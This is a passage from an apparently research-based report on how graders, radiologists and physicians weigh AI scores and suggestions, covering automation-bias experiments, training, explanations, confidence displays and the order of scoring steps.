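If the AI based its prediction on independent evidence, the radiologist should multiply 2/3 by 3.9. This gives odds of about 2.6 to 1, or a probability of 72%. The result is higher than either estimate, neither of which was above 40%, because two independent warnings are stronger evidence than one. If the AI instead responded only to the shadow that the radiologist already took into account, its prediction would add nothing, and the radiologist should stay at 40%.

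With the exponents from the experiment, the radiologist ends up at about 50% in either case. When the AI has independent evidence, the radiologist gives it too little weight and moves too little. When the AI relies only on the shadow, the radiologist shouldn't move at all, and doing so counts the same evidence twice. Giving the AI little weight limits the error from double counting, so a radiologist who learned only to trust the AI more could end up further from the right answer.

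These errors can explain why uncertain predictions did harm, but underweighting alone would only have made the AI less helpful. A prediction of 30% is low but still well above the starting rate of 10%, so a radiologist who treats it as independent evidence will raise their own estimate. In the experiment, radiologists did so on average when the AI predicted between 20% and 60%.

The radiologists gave the AI too little weight, but not because they thought it was poor. They had read about its performance and seen fifty examples, and in a survey at the end only 16% of them considered it inaccurate. The model of their behaviour is still a simplification, and Agarwal and colleagues did not register their comparison of models in advance. But the Danish physicians described earlier also counted a test result twice when the AI had already used it.

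Nobody has estimated these exponents for graders, though graders have plenty of opportunities to make both errors. If a fluent essay impresses a grader and the AI scores it highly for the same fluency, the AI score only weakly confirms the grader's view. An AI score that reflects a factual error the grader missed contains new evidence and deserves much more weight. A grader who moves a fixed fraction of the way toward every AI score will give too much weight to the first kind of score and too little to the second.

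## Whether expertise and training protect graders

A school worried about wrong AI scores might have its most experienced graders check them, or train everyone who does the checking. The likely benefit depends on what kind of expertise the graders have. "Expertise" can mean skill at scoring without help, knowledge of how the AI fails, or confidence in one's own judgement, and each should have a different effect on how often wrong scores mislead graders.

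### Skill, knowledge and confidence

If a grader gives the fire-and-wine answer a 4 and the AI mistakenly gives it a 6, the earlier weighting formula raises the grader's score to 5 when the two are equally accurate. If the grader's errors are half as large as the AI's, the formula gives the AI's score only a fifth of the weight, and the grader's score rises to 4.4. A skilled grader should also find it easier to see what is wrong with the 6.

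Confidence without skill protects a grader just as well from the AI's errors, but it also makes them correct less of their own. A grader who wrongly believes that their errors are half as large also stops at 4.4. If that grader's blind score is a mistaken 2 and the AI proposes the correct 4, they move only to 2.4, when proper weighting would take them to 3.

Knowing how an AI fails should make a grader resist it selectively. For example, a grader who knows that the AI gives credit for keywords can look harder at answers full of keywords and still accept its corrections elsewhere. Knowing only that AI can be wrong leads a grader to give less weight to every AI score, much as overconfidence in their own judgement does.

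Skill and specific knowledge should lead graders to reject more wrong scores without rejecting more correct ones, while overconfidence and general distrust should lead them to reject more wrong and correct scores alike. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) summarises an experiment with 249 people in which those who overestimated their own competence tended to discount AI recommendations they should have accepted. It also describes other work in which people whose confidence better matched their accuracy relied on AI more sensibly and did better with it.

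### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

Teaching experience made no significant difference to the Greek teachers' extra deference to an algorithm, but their task was so easy that experience had little chance to help. Medical studies have used harder tasks.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. They rated how suspicious each mammogram looked on a standard scale called BI-RADS. Its categories are ordered, like exam marks, so a suggestion can be too high or too low. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

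| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The eleven inexperienced radiologists had been reading mammograms for an average of five months, according to Diagnostic Imaging. The very experienced ones averaged more than 15 years, Inside Precision Medicine reports, but they still misread more than half of the mammograms when the suggestion was wrong. Moderate experience made little difference to accuracy, though it did reduce the bias from suggestions that were too high. On Dratsch and colleagues' measure of that bias, the inexperienced group averaged 4.0, the moderately experienced 2.4 and the very experienced 1.2.

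In the column for right suggestions, all the groups of radiologists did about equally well. This is what we would expect if the veterans' advantage came from skill. If experience had simply made them more stubborn, they would have rejected more good suggestions.

Experience gave only a small practical advantage. If the rates in the table apply to the 40 test mammograms, the inexperienced group classified about 62% of them correctly, the moderately experienced group 64% and the very experienced group 71%. The suggestions were right for 28 of the 40, or 70%. The two less experienced groups would therefore have done better by copying the suggestions, while the very experienced group, with fifteen years of practice, did about one percentage point better than copying would have.

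The drop in accuracy shouldn't be attributed entirely to the AI misleading radiologists. Every reading came with a suggestion, so radiologists who saw a wrong one also lost the help of a right one. Even radiologists who ignored the AI would have misclassified some mammograms. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds that the ten correct suggestions at the start served to make the system credible. By Collins's reasoning, trusting a system with such a record is hardly a bias. The review also warns against applying the figures directly to practice.

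Progress in AI since 2023 doesn't make the result obsolete, because the researchers chose which suggestions would be wrong. The experiment measures how radiologists respond to a wrong suggestion, not how often a real system would produce one.

### Experience in other diagnoses

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* is a smaller study, but its nine readers judged scans both with and without AI, so the two sets of ratings can be compared. The AI sometimes marked a harmless feature, such as an artery that splits and rejoins, as a possible aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these cases as unremarkable without AI and 23% with the false finding on screen. The rate fell from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% among very experienced readers.

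The groups did about equally well on these scans without AI and differed only in how well they resisted its errors. The veterans may have recognised what the AI had mistaken for an aneurysm, or they may just have been more confident. Each percentage comes from 30 readings, apparently by three people, so one unusual reader could account for much of the pattern.

*Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* measured both how far the AI misled clinicians about ear infections and how far they clung to a wrong diagnosis when the AI was right. The index of automation bias, on which values above 1 mean that the AI misled clinicians, fell from 1.4 for medical students to 0.9 for clinicians with at least eleven years' experience. The index of clinging to a wrong diagnosis also fell, from 1.1 to 0.68. Experienced clinicians were less easily misled and also less likely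 to reject a good correction, and confidence alone would not produce both results.

Other results are harder to interpret. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong AI feedback reduced students' accuracy by 9.6% and qualified radiographers' by 4.3%, but the radiographers also trusted AI less, so either skill or distrust could explain the difference. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a study of 20 radiology residents, misleading estimates nearly halved early-stage residents' accuracy on malignant cases, while the accuracy of residents who had completed a breast imaging rotation stayed about the same. Even when the AI was right, the early-stage residents chose the right BI-RADS category for only 44% of malignant cases, so they seem to have lacked the skill to use good advice as well as to resist bad advice.

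This fits the essay-scoring experiment, in which novices gained more from AI feedback than experts did. AI scores can help less skilled graders more when correct, but also harm their grading more when wrong.

Confidence looks like a poor guide to accuracy for people working with AI. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when a support system suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it did not. They felt somewhat more confident with the system switched on (p = 0.058), but their confidence did not vary with whether the system was right.

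### Physicians with training in AI

Years of reading mammograms do not necessarily teach a radiologist about AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial, run in Pakistan in 2025, with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on what large language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

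Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations. About 70% of physicians in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. Other physicians, who didn't know which group a participant was in, scored the diagnoses and the reasoning behind them.

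Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% and those given flawed ones scored 73.3%, a difference of 14.0 points after adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their top diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. These figures are averages over all six cases, but the flawed recommendations contained errors in only three. If scores in the other three cases were unaffected, the adjusted loss averaged about 28 points in the cases with errors.

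Twenty hours of training did not make physicians immune to wrong advice. The trial could not measure whether the training helped, because every physician had taken the course. It also had no group without ChatGPT, so the 14 points again combine the harm from wrong advice with the loss of right advice. The trial compared kinds of advice rather than levels of clinical experience, so it did not test whether more experienced physicians resist wrong advice better.

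In a follow-up, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested an addition to such training. They gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. In three of the cases, the recommendations contained serious planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a numerical rating and traffic-light colour for each recommendation, based on the average judgement of three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

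That is a gain in final performance, which few studies of warnings can show. But the physicians didn't necessarily become better at recognising errors themselves, since the colours marked which recommendations to doubt. The design also doesn't separate the effect of the colours from that of the general accuracy figure. The colours seem the more likely cause, because physicians can't use a general figure to identify which three cases to check.

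### Lessons, practice and warnings

General lessons about AI can make people more suspicious of it without making them better at judging its answers. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, gave 36 Estonian school students eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's answers, half of which were wrong. Some students first spent about four minutes reading a text about how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it wisely. The others read only a general introduction.

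Students who had read the full text followed 49% of the wrong answers, compared with 56% in the other group. They also rejected 37% of the correct answers, compared with 19%. Overall, they correctly followed or rejected the answer on about 4.6 of the eight puzzles, compared with 5.0 for the other students. The text increased how much students said they knew about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but it did not improve their decisions overall.

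The increase in how often correct answers were rejected was statistically significant, but the decrease in how often wrong answers were followed was not. The sample is too small to rule out a real benefit. The 95% confidence interval for the change in wrong answers followed, calculated from the reported figures, runs from a fall of about 27 percentage points to a rise of about 13.

The students' answers also show that correcting an error takes skill as well as suspicion. Across both groups, students rejected a wrong answer 69 times but then picked the right one only 22 times, or 32%. Random guessing among the four remaining options would have given 25%. A grader who correctly doubts a score of 6 but can't score the answer unaided is in much the same position.

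A longer intervention had more effect on how students checked. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), middle-school students who had attended a short AI-literacy workshop asked more follow-up questions than students who had not when a prompt was too vague to produce a good answer, and they accepted vague prompts less often. They were only slightly better overall at telling vague prompts from precise ones, and that difference may be due to chance.

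More specific warnings may work better. Puppart and Aru cite a 2021 experiment by Chiang and Yin in which a short text warning people that an AI performed worse on unfamiliar data significantly reduced over-reliance. People can learn from such a warning when to be suspicious. Even a general warning helped in the fictitious-disease experiments. Dong and colleagues had no unwarned group, so the effect of their warning to the video experts is unknown.

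Seeing an AI fail over a long period of work may not teach graders to recognise its errors. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), physicians saw an AI's classification of patients into two groups and evidence of how well a treatment worked. The treatment worked equally well in both groups, which contradicted the classification, but the physicians kept trusting the AI. In a second experiment, the treatment did not work at all, and the physicians failed to notice. Graders may therefore need feedback that explicitly points out the AI's errors, but teachers who mark scripts with an AI usually get no feedback.

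According to RSNA, a radiology society, Dratsch has also proposed teaching users how the system reasons and making them feel accountable for their decisions. The mammography study tested neither safeguard. Money seems a weak substitute for accountability. *Bias in the Loop* reports that in the experiment with 2,784 people, bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect on how well they checked AI-generated labels.

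The most relevant training for teachers is still unproven. In August 2026, Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* reported that the researchers behind the Greek experiment were still developing a programme on AI oversight. One of them, Megalokonomou, said that "it's not enough to just tell people AI can be wrong" and that teachers need to see how and when their own judgement is likely to go wrong. Comfort with technology is evidently no substitute for training, since the extra deference to harsh AI marks was clearest among younger, postgraduate and technologically confident teachers.

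The trial of AI training by Goulas and colleagues, mentioned earlier, was to enrol 1,200 teachers, half of whom would start an eight-week course at once while the others waited. The 600 who started would spend five weeks on using AI in teaching. For the last three weeks, 300 of them would learn to find errors and bias in AI output, and the other 300 would learn about digital tools without AI. Comparing these two groups would separate the effect of oversight training from that of general familiarity with AI. The outcomes include the marks teachers give when they can see an AI recommendation, but the registry lists no results.

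### Choosing and preparing graders

The evidence is strongest for skill at the task itself. In the mammography and otitis studies, more experienced people were better at resisting wrong advice and didn't reject more good advice. Among the Estonian students, suspicion without skill achieved little. Knowledge of an AI's specific failures is the next most promising protection, but no published trial has shown that teaching it makes graders more accurate. The case for confidence is weakest, because confident graders keep their own wrong scores as well as their correct ones.

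The evidence that skill protects against AI errors comes from medicine, from groups as small as three people, and from comparisons between people who differ in age and trust in AI as well as experience. None of these studies measured skill, knowledge and confidence separately in the same people, so the size of each effect is unknown. Years of service are also a crude measure of skill at a particular task. The experts who missed the DNA replication error, for example, all had teaching experience.

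An exam board could measure the relevant skill directly by asking prospective graders to score a sample of scripts blind. It could then show them AI scores for other scripts, some with planted errors, and count how many wrong scores and how many correct scores each grader rejects. Both counts are needed because a grader who rejects every score would catch every error.

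## How explanations, confidence displays and the order of steps affect checking

Even a skilled grader has to check an AI score to find out that it is wrong, and checking takes time that the AI was meant to save. Designers of grading tools have tried to make checking easier by having the AI explain its scores or state its confidence in them. They have also tried hiding the AI score until the grader has entered their own.

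### Explanations as a way to verify a score

Fok and Weld argue in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) that an explanation helps only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer with less effort than working it out would take. For a single decision, they argue, it hardly matters whether the explanation reveals how the AI reached its answer. Their main example is a maze. If an AI reports only that the maze has a way out, you have to solve the maze to check. If the AI also draws the route, you can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall.

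The same idea gives a rough test for a grading tool. Let *t* be the time a grader needs to mark a script from scratch, *c* the time needed to check an AI score with the help of its explanation, and *r* the share of AI scores that the grader rejects and has to mark again. Checking every score saves time only if

c + rt < t, or equivalently c < (1 − r)t.

If an essay takes ten minutes to mark, and the grader rejects a fifth of the AI scores and re-marks those essays in full, checking saves time only if it takes less than eight minutes per essay. A two-minute check reduces the average to four minutes per essay, while a nine-minute check raises it to eleven. This calculation does not account for errors that the check misses.

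Now suppose that the AI wrongly gives the fire-and-wine answer a 6 instead of a 4, and justifies the score in one of these two ways:

- "Full marks. The sentence about expensive wine defines efficiency as the ratio of output to input."
- "Full marks. A clear and confident answer, with a memorable example that shows real understanding of both terms."

A grader can check the claim about the wine in a few seconds and see that the 6 is wrong, because the sentence contains an example but no ratio. There is nothing to check in the general praise. The grader may agree with it because the example is memorable, and still not know whether the answer deserves a 6. To find out, they would have to mark the answer again by comparing it with the model answer. Even with the more specific rationale, the grader can't arrive at 4 without knowing how many points the ratio is worth.

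Pointing to a line works less well when the AI deducts marks for something missing. If the AI gives the answer a 2 because "the student never discusses efficiency", a grader who remembers the wine can refute this at once. But if the claim is true, confirming it means reading the whole script, which is most of the work of marking a long essay. Fok and Weld note the same limitation in their maze example. A route that runs into a wall shows that the AI's explanation is wrong, but the maze may still have another way out. Likewise, a correct score can come with a faulty reason, and a grader who finds the fault may reject the score too.

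A quotation can show that an essay mentions a counterargument, but some criteria, such as depth, can only be judged from the whole essay. Checking also requires subject knowledge, as the overlooked DNA replication error showed.

Fok and Weld support their argument with a list of 29 tasks from published experiments. They judge that the explanations allowed people to verify the AI's answer in only five, including mazes and trivia questions. In all five, the person and the AI together did better than either alone, which is called complementary performance. Three of the other 24 tasks also produced complementary performance, but they did so without explanations as well. This split is weaker evidence than it looks, because Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were known. Most of the explanations on the list showed which words or facts had influenced the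 AI, and few were written to help anyone verify an answer.

### Explanations that increase agreement

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, an influential study that predates current language models, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) recruited 1,626 people online. Each participant judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive or negative, or answered 20 reasoning questions like those in American law school admission tests. The researchers chose items on which the AI was about as accurate as people, getting 84% of the reviews and 65% of the reasoning questions right. Everyone who had AI help saw its answer and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, which highlighted influential words in the reviews or gave a short written argument for an answer to the reasoning question.

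On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. When they saw the AI's answer and confidence, they were right 89% of the time, better than either people or the AI alone. Adding highlights brought accuracy to 88%. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over the confidence display in any of the three tasks. They made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

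The book reviews were a partial exception. When the AI was wrong about one, people who saw its highlights did about 5% better than those who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people found most of these errors obvious and may then have learned to rely on the AI less. Participants found out after every item whether they had been right, which graders rarely do.

For the reasoning questions, one of the researchers wrote a concise argument for every option, including the wrong ones. Language models can now do the same for scores, and a fluent argument for a 6 may read as well as one for a 4. The researchers also tried showing arguments for the AI's two most likely answers when its confidence was low. People then agreed with its low-confidence answers less often, but their overall accuracy did not improve. They still had to work out the right answer themselves, as the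 Estonian students did after rejecting a wrong answer from ChatGPT.

Users liked the explanations more than the results warranted. On the beer reviews, 70% of people who saw expert-written explanations adapted to the AI's confidence found the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence. A school that chooses a grading tool by asking teachers which version they find most helpful could easily choose one that doesn't improve their marking.

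Showing similar cases may be riskier still. In Casolin, Salim and Newell's *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), an experiment with 274 participants, no style of explanation improved reliance compared with advice alone. Explanations that included examples seemed to make the AI's predictions easier to interpret, yet people who saw them relied more on wrong advice. In grading, this would mean showing a teacher other scripts that received a 6. Those scripts may well deserve their scores, but that doesn't show whether the new script is as good.

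### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people choose, perhaps without much reflection, whether checking an AI is worth the effort, and are not bound to accept what it explains to them. They point out that people rarely use a suggested automatic reply for an important email to their boss.

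A grader with a fixed amount of time may check less as the AI improves, without becoming lazier or more gullible, because each error takes longer to find. If one AI score in four is wrong and each check takes two minutes, a grader who checks every score finds an error every eight minutes on average, at best. If one in twenty is wrong, the average rises to 40 minutes.

In five studies with 731 participants, Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this account by having people find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. On easy mazes, people accepted wrong answers about as often with an explanation as without one. On harder mazes, which took more effort to solve alone, explanations reduced over-reliance. Explanations also reduced it more when they were easier to understand, and people accepted fewer wrong answers when accuracy earned them more money. In the last study, participants valued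 explanations more on harder mazes and when the explanations were easier to read.

The researchers think earlier experiments often found no benefit from explanations because reading the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task. For instance, an argument about a reading passage makes sense only to someone who has read the passage. This account fits the reasoning questions used by Bansal and colleagues, and it suggests that explanations should help graders most with long answers and least with one-word answers.

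The maze results show that explanations can reduce over-reliance, but mazes suit the theory unusually well because anyone can tell whether a route crosses a wall, and competent people won't disagree about it. The effect of money may not carry over to grading either, since bonuses had an inconsistent effect on people checking AI-generated labels.

### Written reasons for judgements about teaching

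*AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations on a task closer to grading. The researchers asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online to judge whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective. They taught participants to count praise as effective if it was specific and referred to the student's effort, which rules out a bare "good job". GPT-4 supplied a yes-or-no label, and the researchers selected items so that 80% of its labels were right. Each participant judged 20 responses with each of five displays.

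The table combines the two groups, weighted by size. The last column gives average seconds per item, first for tutors and then for the people recruited online, after the researchers removed extreme times.

| Display | Errors where the AI was wrong | Errors where the AI was right | Overall accuracy | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 53% | 24% | 71% | 6.7 / 7.2 |
| Label only | 71% | 17% | 72% | 5.9 / 6.9 |
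| Label and written reasons | 77% | 14% | 74% | 10.3 / 11.9 |
| Label and highlights | 72% | 15% | 73% | 11.1 / 12.6 |
| Label, reasons and highlights | 78% | 12% | 75% | 11.9 / 12.1 |

Written reasons made people significantly more likely to accept the AI's label both when it was wrong and when it was right. Highlights did not significantly change acceptance in either case. Neither kind of explanation significantly improved overall accuracy, and people did worse than the AI alone with every display.

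The slight gain in accuracy from written reasons depends on how accurate the AI was. Compared with the label alone, reasons raised the error rate by about 6.6 percentage points on items the AI got wrong and lowered it by about 3.4 points on items it got right. If these effects stayed the same at other levels of AI accuracy, reasons would improve overall accuracy only when the AI was right more than about two thirds of the time, and would reduce it when the AI was right less often. We would expect this pattern if the reasons mainly persuaded people to accept the AI's labels, without helping them tell good labels from bad ones.

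The task times support the argument about effort. People needed about seven seconds to judge a response without any AI, so an explanation had little chance of saving them effort. Adding reasons to the label made the task take about three quarters longer. The highlights marked the parts of a response that met the standard for effective praise, but three of every four AI errors were good responses that the AI had labelled ineffective, where it presumably had little to highlight.

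Without AI, the trained tutors were no more accurate than the others, and with it they were slightly less accurate. They accepted fewer wrong labels but also rejected more correct ones. Their training seems to have increased their confidence more than their skill at this task.

### Step-by-step explanations for maths teachers

In *Smarter Together*, Uma, Ghosh and Mustaqim (2026) tested explanations with 14 experienced primary-school maths teachers. All worked for Geniebook, an education company that funded the research and employs two of the authors. The company's system uses several AI agents to find the relevant marking guideline, write a rubric, mark the answer twice and settle disagreements. It then labels its confidence in the mark as high or low.

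Some of the explanations are easy to verify. In one example, the student named the correct angle but wrote its letters in lower case. The AI gave no mark and cited a guideline requiring capital letters when the question uses them. A teacher can quickly confirm both facts, even if they disagree with the guideline.

Each teacher worked through 32 questions under time pressure. They could mark a question themselves or ask for the AI's mark, which they could then accept or change. They saw a staged explanation for half of the questions, with the guideline, the rubric and the reasons for each step, and a short summary for the rest. The table shows the share of AI marks that teachers changed after asking to see them.

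| Explanation and confidence label | Wrong AI marks changed | Correct AI marks changed |
|---|---|---|
| Staged, high confidence | 57% | 5% |
| Staged, low confidence | 62% | 14% |
| Summary, high confidence | 64% | 13% |
| Summary, low confidence | 69% | 36% |

With staged explanations, teachers were better at leaving correct marks alone but slightly worse at catching wrong ones. Uma and colleagues emphasise that a changed mark was a stronger sign of a real error, but acknowledge that teachers may have relied on the staged version too much. One teacher explained that the AI was using the right rubric and guideline, so "it seems like its mark should be correct". A detailed explanation can contain several true statements and still support a wrong mark. This teacher had verified that the rule was right, but not that the AI had applied it correctly to the student's work.

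With only 14 teachers, differences of a few points could be due to chance. The researchers also balanced the questions for AI accuracy, so wrong marks were presumably much more common than in normal use, where teachers may catch a smaller share of them.

The timings fit the effort-based account well. On questions worth one or two marks, teachers were fastest when they marked alone, although they may have chosen the easiest ones to mark this way. On questions worth three or four marks, staged explanations were faster than marking alone. Summaries were quick to use on short questions but slow on long ones, especially when teachers overturned the AI's mark after seeing it, which took 15 to 20 seconds longer than with staged explanations. One teacher preferred to mark an easy question alone when the AI's mark had low confidence, because "it's faster than reading an explanation".

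Teachers rated the summaries slightly higher for trust and ease of understanding, and rated the staged explanations as more mentally demanding (5.9 against 4.9 on a ten-point scale). Yet they accepted more of the AI's marks with the staged explanations. Some valued these for reasons largely unrelated to catching errors, such as being able to show a parent where a mark came from. That is a good reason to keep a detailed record, even if the grader sees only part of it while marking.

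The Michigan trial by Lu and colleagues compared their whole tool with a version without AI, so it can't show how much the highlighted sentences contributed.

### Confidence and calibration

Confidence figures could help graders see which AI scores most need checking. A grader could then spend more time on scores with a one-in-four chance of being wrong than on those with a one-in-a-hundred chance.

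Confidence displays help graders check AI scores only if the stated confidence is accurate. An AI is *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. For exam scores, someone first has to decide whether "correct" means the exact reference score or anything within a point of it. AI models are often overconfident, but developers can compare a model's stated confidence with its actual accuracy on a separate set of examples and adjust the figures.

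Calibration alone doesn't make confidence figures useful. They also need to be lower for wrong scores than for correct ones. An AI that scores 80% of scripts correctly and reports 80% confidence for every script is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence figures don't help graders choose which scripts to check. In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, seven of the AI's eight errors on each set of reviews were in the less confident half of its answers. This may help explain why people did well with the confidence display, though the experiment had no group that saw the AI's answers without it.

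*Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (Cao, Liu and Huang, 2024) compared ways of showing an AI's confidence to 50 people with no training in diagnosing skin cancer. For each of 15 pictures, three of melanomas and twelve of harmless moles, participants gave an initial answer, saw the AI's answer and could then change their own. One group saw no confidence figure, another saw the AI's raw figure, and a third saw a calibrated percentage. The fourth group saw the calibrated figure as a frequency, for example that in 100 similar cases the AI would call 72 benign and be correct on 51 of those.

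The AI was right on 12 of the 15 pictures (80%). Participants were right 53% of the time at first and 67% after seeing the AI's answers. Their accuracy rose on every picture the AI got right and fell on every picture it got wrong. The table shows the AI's three errors and two of its successes, with its raw confidence for each.

| Picture | AI's answer | AI's confidence | Participants right at first | Participants right at the end |
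|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | Wrong | 94% | 86% | 46% |
| Mole A | Wrong | 82% | 74% | 32% |
| Mole B | Wrong | 64% | 12% | 4% |
| Mole C | Right | 96% | 28% | 74% |
| Mole D | Right | 100% | 6% | 56% |

On the melanoma, a large majority of participants answered correctly before they saw the AI's confident but wrong answer, and only a minority did afterwards. In practice, people who had been right to worry would have concluded that a cancer was harmless. On Mole B, most participants had made the same mistake as the AI, so its answer seemed to confirm theirs. Across the experiment, people whose first answer matched the AI's changed it in only 6 of 375 cases. A grader who shares an error with the AI is just as unlikely to reconsider it.

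When participants disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 53% of the time, whether it was right (154 of 289 cases) or wrong (46 of 86). These counts come from the paper's reported totals. Switching helped participants only because the AI was right in most disagreements, and they would have done better by copying it every time.

None of the displays significantly reduced switching to wrong answers. The rate was 44% without a confidence figure and between 50% and 61% with one, but each group had only about twenty such cases. The frequency display was the only one with which people switched more often when the AI was more confident. Cao and colleagues conclude that it helped people adjust their reliance on the AI, and earlier research suggests that frequencies are easier to understand than percentages.

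The frequency display couldn't protect people from the melanoma error, because the AI's confidence was high there too, at 94% before calibration and 85% after. The display's wording also seems to count the uncertainty twice. If an AI has 72% confidence that a picture is benign, it should label all 100 similar pictures benign and be correct for about 72. In the display, it would label only 72 benign and be correct for about 51. Some of the display's effect may have come from making the AI look less reliable than it was.

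The simpler labels in the Geniebook study clearly influenced teachers. With staged explanations, they accepted 84% of the AI's high-confidence marks and 48% of its low-confidence ones. With summaries, they accepted 73% and 38%. (Questions that teachers marked themselves count as not accepted.) But the label did little to help them find errors among the marks they looked at. With either kind of explanation, the share of wrong marks that teachers changed was about five percentage points higher when confidence was low. The share of correct marks they changed was also higher, by 9 points with staged explanations and 23 with summaries.

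Uma and colleagues nevertheless recommend showing a summary first when confidence is low, so that teachers see the risk quickly. Compared with staged explanations, this would catch about 7 more of every 100 wrong low-confidence marks, but teachers would also change about 22 more of every 100 correct ones. That could be worthwhile if a change sends the script to a second marker, but not if the teacher's mark is final. One participant doubted the confidence label, asking, "If your AI isn't 100% accurate, how is its confidence accurate?" A developer could answer by showing teachers how often high-confidence marks have been wrong.

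### Recording a score before seeing the AI score

Designers can also change when the AI score appears. Asking graders to score the work before they see the AI's score is one of several *cognitive forcing* techniques, which make people think before they can follow the AI. Others delay the AI's answer or show it only on request.

A 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos is the standard reference for cognitive forcing techniques. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) reports that people relied less on wrong AI advice when they had to answer before seeing it. But Vasconcelos and colleagues report that cognitive forcing in the 2021 experiment also reduced reliance on correct advice, which offset the benefit, and that participants performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least.

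Other experiments with lay people found that recording a prediction first had little effect. Fogliato and colleagues cite one by Green and Chen in which it slightly improved accuracy, and an earlier one of their own in which it made no detectable difference. They therefore tested the order of steps with specialists doing their usual work.

Nineteen veterinary radiologists examined X-rays of 40 dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings each one showed. One group saw the AI's predictions from the start. The other group recorded a provisional diagnosis for each X-ray, then saw the predictions and could revise it. The reference answer was the majority view of 10 to 13 radiologists who had read each image independently. The researchers deliberately included many images on which those radiologists had disagreed.

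Radiologists who recorded a diagnosis before seeing the AI's predictions agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely revised their answers afterwards. Like the video experts, they therefore avoided some of the AI's errors but kept some of their own. The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, but seeing its predictions first improved their diagnoses only marginally because they also adopted its mistakes.

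The order of steps made little difference for critical or life-threatening findings. This fits the idea that people check more carefully when an error would have serious consequences, and it suggests that a blind score may matter more for routine scripts than for those a grader already knows to be important. But the study split only 19 radiologists between two groups, so individual differences could have affected any of these results.

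Radiologists who recorded a diagnosis before seeing the AI's predictions took no longer than those who saw the predictions at once. The second group apparently still examined the X-rays, so they saved little time. A teacher who can accept an AI score without reading the essay could save much more, but would no longer be checking the score. Other techniques can be slower, and Fogliato and colleagues note that earlier gains from cognitive forcing required extra time.

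A blind answer doesn't protect everyone equally. The participants in the skin-cancer experiment all answered before seeing the AI, yet they gave up a correct answer about half the time when the AI contradicted it. They were beginners using an AI that was usually right, while the veterinary radiologists and the video experts had professional judgements to defend. Graders who record a blind score still need a reason to trust it. The skin-cancer participants were also more likely to switch when they were less sure of their first answer, so asking graders to record their confidence with the blind score could show which of them are likely to switch to the AI's score.

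The radiologists who answered first found the AI less useful. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion, perhaps because they had already committed to an answer. An exam board that collects blind scores shouldn't rely on graders to ask for a second opinion. It can automatically compare the blind score with the AI score and send large disagreements to a second examiner, who would ideally mark the script without seeing either score.

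## Appropriate reliance: when following the AI is the right decision

Suppose a grader knows that an AI's scores are right nine times in ten and that their own are right seven times in ten. The grader is unsure about ten scripts and follows the AI on all of them. Nine of the final scores are right, but the tenth student gets a 6 for work that deserves a 4. Was the grader wrong to follow the AI on the tenth script?

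Many researchers call reliance appropriate only when a person accepts correct advice and rejects wrong advice. Fok and Weld call this *outcome-graded* reliance and argue instead for a *strategy-graded* definition, under which following the AI is appropriate when it can be expected to do better than the person. If a grader accepts ten scores from such an AI and one turns out to be wrong, accepting that score was inappropriate by the first definition but appropriate by the second.

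They give two reasons for judging reliance by strategy rather than by outcome. First, an outcome can't be judged until the result is known, and it seems odd to say that a patient was wrong to see the best doctor in the world because the treatment failed. Second, identical cases can have different outcomes. If two loan applications are identical and only one borrower defaults, then judged by outcome, a lender who followed the AI on both was right once and wrong once, despite making the same decision on the same evidence.

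The loan argument is weaker for grading. A loan application can't show for certain whether the borrower will repay, but a script's score should depend on what the student wrote, so two identical scripts should get the same score. Still, a grader who lacks the time or knowledge to tell two different scripts apart is in much the same position as the lender.

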